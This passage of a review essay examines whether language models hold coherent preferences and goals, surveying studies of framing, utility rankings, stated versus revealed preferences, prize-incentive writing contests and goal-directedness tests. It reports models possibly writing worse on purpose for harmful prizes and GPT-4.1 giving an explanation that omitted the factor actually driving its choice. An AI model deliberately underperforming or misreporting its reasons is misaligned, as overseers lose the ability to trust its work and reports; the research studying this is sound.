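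Only the conformity experiment covered more than one model, so most of these findings apply to gpt-oss-120B alone. The framing experiment used just one textbook scenario and one invented one, so the larger effect on invented content could be due to something about that particular story.

### The same gamble in words and in symbols

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, compared stories with pure notation. He wrote original scenarios in which a model chose between three options: a certain half point, an even chance of one point, or a one-in-four chance of two points. All three are worth half a point on average:

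1 × 0.5 = 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

Each scenario had a version about gains and one about losses. Five models answered every version 25 times: GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. The table combines their answers.

| Scenario | Safe option, gains | Safe option, losses |
|---|---|---|
| Business merger | 62.4% | 65.6% |
| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% |
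| Championship game | 88.8% | 8.0% |
| Maritime crisis | 54.6% | 24.2% |
| Border dispute | 67.5% | 25.2% |
| Trade route | 82.1% | 88.0% |

Models took more risks with losses in the game and the two territorial disputes, as people do in the classic experiments, but did the opposite in the career scenario. Payne argues that simple memory of the research cannot explain this, because a model that had only learned to gamble when losing would do so in every scenario. He thinks models pick up habits of judgement from the language people use in each setting. On this view, they imitate how a coach talks and chooses in one scenario and how a chief executive does in another.

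The two versions often describe different situations, though. In the championship game, the score is tied with two minutes left in the gain version, but the team is 15 points behind in the loss version. A coach who cares only about winning should take a guaranteed half-point lead when the game is tied, because any lead wins. At 15 points down, a guaranteed half point is useless and a wild attack at least feels like an attempt, although none of the options could close the gap on the numbers given. A model that switches from safety to attack may well be pursuing the same aim in both versions, so the largest effect in the study is not clearly an inconsistency.

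Payne's comparison of the border dispute in English and French avoids this problem. The facts and payoffs were the same in both languages, but in the gain version, the models chose the safe option 67.5 percent of the time in English and 40.0 percent in French. This difference violates description invariance, unless the French wording implied something that the English did not.

Payne then gave GPT-4o and o3 the problem in symbols. The prompt listed a starting point, negative for losses and zero for gains, and the probability of each change Δ under each option. He asked the models to pick the option with the highest expected value or say they were indifferent. Payne reports that both models were indifferent in 100 percent of cases, but his detailed counts are 200 out of 200 for o3 and 196 out of 200 for GPT-4o. Neither model showed any sign of a framing effect.

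This is good evidence that both models can do the calculation, even from a negative starting point, so an inability to multiply doesn't explain their choices in the stories. Calculating correctly didn't determine those choices either. In the military scenarios, o3 worked out the expected values correctly about 85 percent of the time, but it still took more risks with losses in the maritime crisis and the border dispute. In one reply, it wrote that all three options had the same average and then chose to deploy forces because of "strategic signalling". In another, it wrote the same thing and chose to negotiate because the other options were riskier.

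The experiment shows much less about the models' preferences, because the symbolic prompt supplied a value function, V(Δ) = Δ. This function makes every unit of change equally valuable, so a chooser who has it is indifferent between the three options by definition. The models were calculating from preferences they had been given. The stories specified no value function, so the models had to supply their own value for half a point of territory or career advancement.

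Moving from words to symbols therefore changed both the format and whether the prompt stated a value function, and either change could explain why the framing effect disappeared. A fairer comparison would keep the stories and add that the decision-maker values every point equally and cares about nothing else. It would also help to test symbols without a value function, so that the model would have to use its own.

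In a final version, Payne required the models to choose one option, and they picked the certain half point in all 399 valid answers. He interprets this as an aversion to risk that the models already had, and in the reply he quotes, o3 called the risk-free option "a natural tie-breaker". But the certain option also came first in the list, so a habit of choosing the first of several equal answers would have produced the same answers. A settled preference for safety should also have appeared in the stories, where the averages were equal too, but both models often gambled in them.

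### Predicting people who are too rational

Unbiased answers rule out imitation only if a model's representation of a person resembles real people. People make framing errors, and language models learn from text that people wrote, so a model that imitated people as they really are would make the same errors.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, tested that assumption on older models. They used 9,831 choices between gambles that human participants had already answered. In one task, the model had to predict what a person would choose, and in another it had to choose as if it were a participant.

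People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with a benchmark that always takes the higher average payoff. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the benchmark and about 0.61 with people's choices. When it acted as a participant, its own choices had a correlation of 0.90 with the benchmark. Less capable models predicted less rational choices, and the correlation with the benchmark was 0.57 for Llama-3-8B. Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o what monkeys would choose, and those predictions were closer to people's choices than its predictions for people were.

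So a model can fail to make human errors even when it is trying to imitate a human, and its unbiased answers could come from imitating people as it expects them to be. Liu and colleagues suggest that editing may contribute to this expectation, because revisions to books and articles remove mistakes in reasoning. People have similar expectations of each other. When Liu and colleagues asked models to judge how much somebody liked an item from that person's choices, GPT-4o's judgements had a correlation of 0.97 with people's judgements, and both were close to what one should infer about a rational chooser.

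Alternatively, step-by-step reasoning may have turned a question about people into an arithmetic problem. Without it, GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of only 0.28 with the highest average payoff, so the rational pattern depended on that reasoning. If a model calculates which gamble is better and reports that gamble as its prediction, it is hard to tell whether it was imitating anyone.

In PsyAgentBench, by contrast, gpt-oss-120B reproduced the human pattern when the prompt named the experiment. The two studies used different models and different questions, but they suggest that a cue pointing to a particular bias produces it more reliably than a request to act like a person. A model's answers, biased or not, can't show by themselves whether it is imitating. The earlier finding that one sentence about being a rational investor shifts answers slightly is also ambiguous, because the sentence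 could prompt a model to imitate an investor or to calculate more carefully.

### Where training puts the biases

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict huge amounts of text. In fine-tuning, it learns from a much smaller set of examples to follow instructions and answer helpfully. Tracing a bias, or its absence, to one of these stages helps to explain its nature.

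Early evidence pointed to fine-tuning as a source of bias. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that the certainty effect, the decoy effect and belief bias were stronger in models fine-tuned to follow instructions than in models without that tuning. The certainty effect is the extra weight people give to outcomes that are certain. In the decoy effect, adding an inferior third option changes the choice between the first two. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true.

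Two years later, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, reached a different conclusion about where the biases begin. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had fine-tuned them on different sets of instructions. On a scale from −1 to 1, the original fine-tuning had raised the certainty effect from 0.09 to 0.17 in T5 but lowered it from 0 to −0.13 in OLMo.

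The researchers then swapped the instructions, so that each model learned from the other's examples as well as its own. They repeated the training three times with different random settings and measured 32 biases in every version. Versions that shared a pretrained model had more similar biases than versions that shared instructions, which suggests that pretraining contributed more to the biases. The researchers found support for this result in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned on the same two sets of instructions. Random variation between training runs made a small difference.

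OLMo and T5 differ in size as well as in the text they were pretrained on, so this comparison can't show that the text alone was responsible. The models are also small and old, and their fine-tuning on instructions did not include the intensive training in mathematical reasoning that seems to bring newer models close to the expected-payoff benchmark. Itzhak and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning can change how strongly a bias shows. It is quite possible that pretraining leaves a model with a range of human habits and that later training determines which appear in its answers.

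Pretraining also exposes a model to textbook discussions, careful advisers, careless gamblers and worked calculations. The model can use that material to produce an unbiased answer under any of the first three explanations, so tracing a bias to pretraining does not show which one is correct.

### Training on the rules of rational choice

Developers could also train for consistency directly. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes doing this with theorems from economics. Each theorem gives rules that a set of choices obeys if and only if some objective could explain all of them. A program could therefore generate choice problems, collect a model's answers, and penalise the model for breaking the rules, without anyone needing to know the right answers.

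The simplest case concerns probabilities. Suppose a model gives a 60 percent chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 50 percent chance that it won't. These add up to 110 percent, and anyone who bets against both at those odds is certain to profit. If the person stakes half a dollar on each bet, the profit is

0.5 × (0.6 + 0.5 − 1) = $0.05,

whatever the weather. The penalty is the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee for each dollar staked, here 5 cents. According to a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, it is zero exactly when the stated probabilities are consistent with one another.

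The next case concerns spending. Suppose a model has $10 each week to spend on rice and beans.

| | Price of rice | Price of beans | Rice bought | Beans bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 | 4 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 | 2 |

In week 1, the model could have bought the week 2 basket for $8, so its choice suggests that it prefers the week 1 basket. In week 2, it could have bought the week 1 basket for $8, so that choice suggests the opposite. No ranking of baskets explains both choices, assuming that more food is always better. Andrews measures how serious the conflict is by how far the budgets in these comparisons must shrink before the conflict disappears. With just under 80 percent of the $10 budget, the model could not have afforded either basket in the other week, so it scores 0.8 and the penalty is 0.2.

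A third test combines beliefs and preferences by checking whether one set of probabilities and one utility function could explain a series of investments. Andrews found no published results for language models on this test.

To cover framing, Andrews also suggests describing each problem in several ways and pooling the answers, so that a change of choice caused by the wording would count as a violation. If this worked, a model could pass tests like the disease problem because its developer had penalised it for failing them.

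Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which training a model to forecast events more accurately also made its probabilities more consistent, although consistency was not the target. This gives the coherence argument some support, but the study concerns beliefs, which have right answers, rather than preferences.

High scores on the spending test don't require sophisticated reasoning either. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on it in a 2023 study, better than people in similar experiments, though the problems involved only two goods and a limited number of budgets. A program that always spends half its money on each good would score a perfect 1. It would buy 5 units of rice and 2.5 of beans in week 1 and the reverse in week 2. At each week's prices, the other week's basket would cost $12.50, which is more than the $10 budget.

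In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) gave Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts series of numbers, extra training on the purchases of simulated consumers whose choices all fitted some utility function. They then had it predict the choices of 154 real people in an experiment. Only 20 of those people were fully consistent, but the extra training still reduced the error by 31 percent for the next choice and by 17 to 18 percent over longer periods. Chronos-2 learned a lot about how consistent shoppers respond to prices, but it only predicted other people's choices, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it prefers one basket to another.

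Aguiar and Kashaev have doubts about penalising inconsistency directly. The penalty might interfere with the rest of training in unexpected ways, someone has to choose its weight, and scores like the 0.8 in the example can depend heavily on the test's design. Andrews presents the method as an addition to other training, and warns that a model could satisfy every rule and still have terrible beliefs and aims.

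### If training can install consistency

Once developers train models to be consistent, passing a consistency test is mainly evidence that the training worked. If the training made 99 percent of models pass, both among those with aims of their own and among those without, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and a pass would be no evidence of such aims. Keeping some test problems out of the training wouldn't fix this, because a model without aims can also learn the general skill of answering consistently.

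Consistency that comes from training may be more than a surface feature. Everything a model does comes from its training in some way, just as people's preferences come from their genes and upbringing, and we don't usually call human preferences fake for that reason. Penalising inconsistent answers might lead a network to develop something like a single ranking of outcomes, since that would help it avoid the penalty. But it could also avoid the penalty by using a rule of thumb, such as spending half its budget on each good, or by translating every question into a standard form and calculating the answer. We can't tell from the answers alone which of these has happened.

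Andrews recommends giving the model one role for each batch of questions, such as a weather forecaster, and checking consistency only within that role, because it isn't clear that different roles should agree. This is reasonable for a product that serves people with different attitudes to risk, such as the retired teacher and the young trader. But a model could then pass every batch even if it ranked outcomes differently in each and had no ranking of its own.

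To look for such a ranking, an experimenter could give the model a series of roles that imply nothing about risk, such as librarian, plumber and translator, and offer it the same gambles in each. The model's own preference should show up in every role. A simple habit of taking the safe option would too, so the experimenter would also have to vary the payoffs and see whether the model switched to the riskier option at the same point in every role.

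## Whether stated choices predict what models do

A model could pass every framing and mental-accounting test without having a settled ranking of the things it chooses between, because each test compares only a few answers. Some researchers have collected thousands of choices from the same model to see whether a single ranking explains them. Even if one does, it might not affect anything the model does besides answering more questions.

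Economists distinguish stated preferences, which are what someone says they prefer, from revealed preferences, which are inferred from their choices in concrete situations. The two often differ in people, who may say they value saving and then not save. The distinction is harder to draw for a language model because it acts almost entirely by producing text.

### One ranking of 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the best case for treating a model's answers as values. They showed 23 models pairs of short descriptions of possible states of the world, drawn from a set of 500 that included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked each model which state it would prefer and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options to estimate how likely each model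 was to choose one outcome over another.

They then looked for one set of scores that would explain all the choices. In their method, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for unsteady answers. The probability that the model picks x over y is

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns any number into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should pick x about 84 percent of the time. Equal averages give 50 percent.

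In larger models, the scores predicted choices more accurately, and cycles like the one with the apple, pear and quince were rarer. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1 percent of sets of three outcomes, compared with a quarter for a chooser who flips a coin for every pair.

An absence of cycles is a weak result on its own. A program that always picks whichever description comes first in the alphabet never produces a cycle, and a utility function fits its choices perfectly, much as Shah's function fits a robot that twitches. Mazeika and colleagues' tests with lotteries are more demanding, and the alphabetical program would fail them. They asked models to compare ordinary outcomes with gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and checked whether the utility of each gamble matched the average utility of its possible results. The match was closer in larger models. It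 also held roughly for events with unstated odds. For example, a Democratic win in the 2028 presidential election had about the utility one would expect from the utilities of the individual candidates.

This is the most direct evidence so far that models become more coherent as they become more capable. Bini and colleagues found that larger models answered preference questions less rationally, but the two studies used different kinds of questions. Most pairs drawn from 500 varied outcomes contain no particular trap, while Bini and colleagues used questions that earlier researchers had chosen because people get them wrong.

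One of Mazeika and colleagues' own results also suggests that larger models would act less consistently over time than smaller ones, if their answers predict their actions. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums delayed by up to five years. GPT-4o's choices closely followed a hyperbolic curve, in which value falls steeply over the first months of delay and more slowly after that, and this type of curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones. Mazeika and colleagues take this to mean that the models give considerable weight to the distant future. But someone who applies such a curve afresh each day will make plans and then abandon them. For instance, they may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but then take the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

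### Are answers actions?

Critics soon objected that Mazeika and colleagues had shown only that models give self-consistent answers to simple questions. A utility maximiser must have consistent preferences and also act on them. To show that a model does this, the critics said, researchers would have to put it in several different settings where its actions have some real effect, and find that one utility function explains its behaviour in all of them.

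The paper's first author replied that in one experiment the model answered open questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum it would save from a fire, instead of choosing between "A" and "B". Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named the outcome with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time. The first author also argued that what a language model says is effectively what it does.

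This reply is partly right. The free answers show that the rankings don't depend entirely on the two-option format, and a model's words can be actions, for example when it writes code that a computer then runs. But the museum question is hypothetical, and it looks like a questionnaire item rather than a message from someone in a burning building. The experiment compares two ways of asking a model what it prefers. Testing whether the same preferences would affect its work requires a separate experiment.

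The models may also have interpreted the questions differently than the researchers intended. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They got this figure by asking about different numbers of people saved in each country, fitting a curve to the utilities, and calculating which numbers had equal utility. One critic pointed out that the model might have been comparing two pieces of news. Learning that 500 people in some country have recovered from a terminal illness also tells you that 500 people there were ill, which may be more surprising for one country than another.

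The critic reran the experiment with options that specified who would be saved and who would die. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini then showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions. The first author replied that the longer options described different states of the world, so their utilities needn't be the same. The first author added that letting models reason before answering also brought the exchange rates much closer to one.

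I think this exchange undermines the ten-to-one figure. If the short and long versions mean the same thing, the models violate description invariance. If they don't, the original question didn't measure how GPT-4o would choose between an American and a Japanese person when it could save only one. The ranking of outcomes may well be stable within one style of question, but it would be little help in predicting how GPT-4o would allocate medical aid.

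### Orderly preferences between investments

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, ran similar tests on financial choices. They offered twelve models pairs of investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the returns vary. The models had to answer "A" or "B" in a single token, the unit of text a model produces at each step, so they couldn't reason in writing first. For the seven openly available models, Buchanan and Foster could also read the internal scores for "A" and "B", which show how strongly a model favours an option.

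The table gives results for six of the models, with 1 as a perfect score in every column.

| Model | Prefers higher return at lower risk | Avoids cycles | Treats identical options alike | Ignores an irrelevant third option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.000 | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |
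| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.000 | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |

The models always chose the better portfolio when one was better in both respects, and they rarely contradicted themselves across three portfolios. Most of them did badly on the last two tests. When both options were the same portfolio, most models strongly favoured one position in the list. This is harmless, because the investor gets the same portfolio either way. The result in the last column is more troubling. When Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was plainly worse than one of the original two, it changed how strongly models preferred one of those two to the other.

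According to Buchanan and Foster, the order of a model's preferences stays fairly stable while their strength does not, so this affects choices only when two options are nearly equal. But competing products often are nearly equal, and a fund manager who knew which bad product to add to the menu might be able to tip a model's choice towards the fund that charges the higher fee.

All twelve models disliked risk, to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster scored a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ as

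μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where a higher β means a stronger dislike of risk. Their estimates of β ran from about 0.003 for two Qwen models to 0.011 for Ministral 3. Take a portfolio that returns 10 percent with a standard deviation of 30, and a safer one that returns 5 percent with a standard deviation of 10. At a β of 0.003 the scores are 7.0 and 4.6, so the riskier portfolio wins. At 0.011 they are −1.0 and 3.6, and the safer one wins. A customer who simply asks for a good portfolio could therefore get a different one depending on which company's model answers.

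Buchanan and Foster also retrained Llama 3.1 (8B) to have a β they chose in advance. They aimed for 0.0001 in one version and 0.0045 in another, and measured 0.000087 and 0.00456 on menus the models had not seen in training. So a developer can install an attitude to risk as well as consistency. Buchanan and Foster did not test whether the installed attitude affects anything besides portfolio choices, or whether it persists when a model reasons at length.

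### General principles and particular cases

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared the principles that models endorse with their choices in specific situations. They wrote 23 general questions, each with several concrete scenarios. For example, GPT-4.1 agreed that it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. Asked about a self-driving car heading for five pedestrians, it chose to swerve when this would kill one other person, but not when it would kill two.

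Gu and colleagues measured the gap as the difference between how often a model favoured a principle in general and how often it did so in the scenarios. If a model favoured a principle 90 percent of the time in general and 50 percent of the time in the scenarios, the gap would be 0.4. The average gap was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to take a side on 84 percent of the general questions, so Gu and colleagues left it out of the comparison.

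Some of these gaps are not real contradictions. A person can believe that one death is acceptable to save five lives and that two are too many. Another general question is about whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner, not about the model's principles.

A more convincing case comes from two scenarios that differ only in the character's name and sex. Gu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 play Peter or Kate, who are equally attractive and earn the same salary, and choose between a better-looking partner and a richer one. It chose looks for Peter and money for Kate. When asked to justify the choice for Kate, its explanation cited compatibility and did not mention that she was a woman. The choices may reflect expectations about men and women more than any preference of the model's own, but the explanation omitted the only thing that had changed between the scenarios. This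 is a good reason not to rely on a model's account of its choices. However, the "revealed" preferences here are answers about imaginary people, so the study compares general answers with specific ones, not with actions.

The size of such a gap also depends heavily on which answers researchers allow. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and justice. They ranked each model's values first from direct comparisons between pairs and then from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. In some runs, models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

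| Direct comparisons | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Model must choose | Model must choose | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Model must choose | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

When the format allowed neutral answers, models gave them in 48 to 100 percent of the direct comparisons. Mahajan and colleagues dropped neutral answers before ranking the values. In the middle row, this removed comparisons on which the model had no firm view, and the remaining ones predicted its choices in the dilemmas fairly well. In the last row, so many answers to the dilemmas were neutral that few remained for ranking the values.

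The same choice of method affects whether capability seems to matter. Sixteen of the models had a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of capability. When only the direct comparisons allowed neutral answers, more capable models had a closer match between stated and revealed values, with a correlation of 0.58. In the other two arrangements, the correlations were −0.20 and −0.04, neither distinguishable from zero. It would be misleading to cite only the first figure as evidence that capable models act on their values.

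These results also bear on Thornley's point about preferential gaps. Mazeika and colleagues forced a choice every time, so their rankings may include many comparisons on which a model would otherwise have said "it depends". Forced answers predict other forced answers well, so they are not just noise. And an agent carrying out a task often can't abstain, because doing nothing also has consequences. But a model probably wouldn't go out of its way to pursue a preference that it shows only when forced to choose.

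Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking as a standing instruction before presenting the dilemmas. This didn't reliably bring the models' choices closer to their rankings, and it moved the Claude models' choices further away.

### Working out costs from diagnoses

Another approach is to infer a model's priorities from its decisions instead of from what it says it values. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this for four medical problems (structural heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying). They tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. For each case, they asked a model how likely the patient was to have the condition. Separately, they asked it to diagnose the patient as ill or healthy, or to defer the decision.

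Suppose the chance of illness is p. A diagnosis of illness is wrong with probability 1 − p, and a diagnosis of health is wrong with probability p. If a false alarm costs 1, a missed illness costs 4 and deferring costs 0.5, the expected costs are

- (1 − p) for diagnosing illness,
- 4p for diagnosing health,
- 0.5 for deferring.

A decision-maker with these costs diagnoses health when p is below 12.5 percent, defers when it is between 12.5 and 50 percent, and diagnoses illness above that. Yamin and colleagues knew the probabilities and a model's decisions, so they looked for the costs that best explained where the model switched from one decision to another. They then counted how often the model's decisions were the best ones given those costs.

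Consistency was substantial but imperfect. The inferred costs also helped predict how much a model would improve if its priorities were corrected. These results go further than showing that models can answer framing questions, because the task requires a model to combine beliefs with priorities over many cases.

But every model had trouble describing the costs that explained its own decisions. Prompting a model to use particular costs didn't reliably work either. So a hospital couldn't find out how a model weighs missed illnesses against false alarms just by asking it, and couldn't assume the model would follow weights the hospital supplied.

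This makes consistent decisions weaker evidence of goals. People who pursue a goal can usually say something about it and adopt a different one when asked, though they also misjudge their own motives. The models seem to have had fairly regular diagnostic habits that they could not report or change very well.

A model could also get a perfect consistency score simply by diagnosing every patient as ill, because that decision is always best if missing an illness is considered bad enough. And the method works only if the model bases its decisions on the probability it states. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, which also covers medical diagnosis, sets out conditions under which the probabilities a model reports can't be the true beliefs of any rational agent. Yamin and colleagues tried other ways of asking for the probabilities and report that their results did not change significantly.

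### Offering models what they prefer

None of these experiments tests whether a model will act to bring about an outcome it says it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) by offering models their preferred outcomes as prizes for good work.

Zhou and Ackerman began with the method Mazeika and colleagues had used. Seven models, among them GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6 Plus, made forced choices between outcomes within each of four groups. One group involved saving the lives of people of different religions, another people of different nationalities, and a third animals of different species. The fourth consisted of government policies. Zhou and Ackerman fitted a separate ranking for each model and group. On average, the rankings correctly predicted 94 percent of the choices not used to fit them, so the models' answers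 were as orderly as earlier work would suggest.

The models then entered imaginary writing competitions, producing essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and Chinese-to-English translations. In each prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. The two versions were otherwise identical.

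Three language models judged each pair of entries in both orders, without seeing the prizes, and the majority decided which entry was better. Zhou and Ackerman left out ties. There were 75 pairs for each combination of model, task and group of outcomes, 8,400 in total.

If the models cared about the outcomes they had ranked highly, the entries written for those outcomes should have won more often. They won 51.2 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6), which is not clearly different from chance. They also did no better than entries written when no prize was offered.

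This result could mean that the judges couldn't tell good writing from bad, or that the models always write equally well. Zhou and Ackerman therefore ran three more comparisons with the same tasks and judging method.

| Difference between the two prompts | Entries from the first prompt that won | Model and task combinations with a clear gain |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked prize | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
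| Strong appeal for effort, or none | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |
| Harmful prize, or no prize | 40.5% | Entries were worse on average |

The appeal for effort told the model that the competition was extremely important and that it should produce the strongest entry it could. The models then wrote longer texts with rarer words. A separate model, which didn't know which prompt had been used for each text, rated the essays as better argued and the translations as more fluent. So the models were able to write better, and the judges were able to detect the improvement.

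The zero in the table's first row is less informative than it looks. Each of the 28 combinations had about 300 pairs, and Zhou and Ackerman set a strict standard to avoid counting lucky results, so a prize had to raise the win rate to nearly 60 percent to count as a clear gain. The overall average is better evidence. It is consistent with a small effect, perhaps a win rate of 53 percent, but an effect anywhere near as large as that of asking for more effort is very unlikely.

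### Objections to the experiment

Some readers suspected that the models knew the competitions were invented and so had no reason to try harder for a prize. Zhou and Ackerman answered that harmful prizes in the same kind of prompt did change the models' writing, and that models that reasoned before writing rarely expressed any suspicion. The second point is stronger evidence. Developers train models to avoid helping with things like biological weapons even in fiction, so a model could write a worse proposal for a harmful cause without believing that anyone would fund it.

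Others found that an appeal for effort improved the models' writing, so the models evidently had not been writing as well as they could. But such an appeal also signals that the user wants a longer and more elaborate text than usual, so it may not work by motivating the model. A model with no interest in the competition would still change its writing in response, just as it would if asked for a shorter essay.

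A third possibility is that the prizes were too small, although some involved saving a thousand lives, and larger gaps between the two prizes did not generally lead to larger differences in quality. The one exception, at the very largest gaps, came entirely from the policy group. The models seem to have written worse when the prize was a policy they ranked near the bottom. The policies they liked best did not improve their writing.

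No comparison with people exists either. A translator might say she would much rather fund a children's hospital than a golf course, yet translate equally well for both because she takes pride in her work or is already doing her best. We would not conclude that she has no preferences. Developers train models to do good work for whoever asks, which could hide a preference in the same way. Zhou and Ackerman's result is therefore better evidence that stated preferences don't drive a model's work than that the model has no preferences.

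Other studies have found links between what models report and what they do. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that five models tended to choose the tasks they had reported being more motivated to do. But a model's report that it would like to do a task may be a prediction that it would do the task well. Zhou and Ackerman avoid this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only what happens if the model succeeds. They also describe a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted which donations they recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. This fits the idea that preferences have little influence except when a model has to give an opinion.

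### Closer to a model's own aims

Questionnaires can't easily detect a model's own goals because answering the question is itself a goal the user assigned. A model that says it would save an elephant before a cockroach has done what the user asked, whether or not it cares about elephants. In the writing competitions, the user asks for the best possible essay under both prompts, without asking the model to care about the prize. If its essays were reliably better when the prize was saving elephants, its instructions would not explain the difference. Strong results on long tasks can't provide this kind of evidence because they show how well a model pursues a goal that someone gave it.

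The experiment also tests whether a model works harder for outcomes it ranks highly, which could easily have turned out to be true. A model with aims of its own might do so, while a competent answerer without aims has no reason to. Suppose, for illustration, that an experiment like this would find an effect half the time in models with such aims and 5 percent of the time in models without them. Finding no effect would then lower someone's confidence that a model has aims of its own from 20 percent to about 12 percent. That is a bigger change than an unbiased answer produced in the earlier example, and in the opposite direction. The change should be smaller if the model resembles the translator who does her best for every client.

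The harmful prizes were the only outcomes in the experiment that affected the models' work. The models may have written worse in order to lose, which would be goal-directed behaviour even if the aim came from safety training. Or the mention of something harmful may have made their writing more hesitant, without any attempt to influence who won.

Reversing the prize would help separate these explanations. The prompt could state that the sponsor will fund the harmful project unless the model's entry wins. A model trying to prevent the project would now have a reason to write as well as possible, whereas a model whose writing was merely disrupted by the topic would still write worse. Experimenters could also reverse the prize for outcomes that models rank highly, and repeat the test across unrelated tasks to see whether a model keeps favouring the same outcome.

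## Experiments on agents given a goal

The writing competitions with prizes were meant to detect a model's own aims. Most experiments on models as agents instead study the pursuit of an assigned goal, which is easier to measure. The experimenter gives the model a goal, puts it in a small simulated world, and checks whether its actions over many steps fit the goal. Unlike a framing question, this tests whether the model acts coherently, but only when it pursues an assigned goal.

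### Having a skill and using it

A model may do badly at a task because it lacks the skill or because it has the skill and doesn't use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to distinguish these causes. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". To measure it, they test separately each skill that a larger task requires, predict how well the model would do on that task if it used those skills fully, and compare the prediction with its actual performance.

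In one task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, choosing among three, four or five. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, but the model could find out their heights only by measuring them, and each measurement was typically off by up to a tenth of the height. The prompt explained this and said that repeated measurements would help. Everitt and colleagues then worked out the score in four steps:

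1. Ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, many times over, and record its errors.
2. Take the true heights from the tower task, add errors drawn from that record, and pick the two blocks that now seem tallest. The average over 10,000 simulations is the tower the model would build if it measured as carefully as it can.
3. Find the average height of a tower made from two random blocks.
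4. Calculate (actual height − random height) / (predicted height − random height).

Suppose the blocks are 9, 8 and 6 centimetres high. A tower of two random blocks averages about 15.3 centimetres. If the simulation predicts 16.8 and the model's towers average 16.2, the model gained 0.9 of the predicted 1.5 centimetres over random choice, so its score is 0.6. A score of 1 means the model used its skills fully. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1, because the prediction includes the model's measurement errors.

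Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and most scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one part of a larger task. When asked to build two towers of equal height, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and went ahead without doing so. Three of its five readings were above 10 centimetres, taller than any block could be.

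A framing question is more like the isolated measuring task than the tower task because it requires only one judgement. A good answer may therefore overstate how carefully the model would weigh the same options in the middle of a long task.

The models ranked in roughly the same order across four block-building tasks, so the score seems to measure a fairly general property of a model. The score was also only moderately sensitive to encouragement. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement the model fell well short of its predicted performance.

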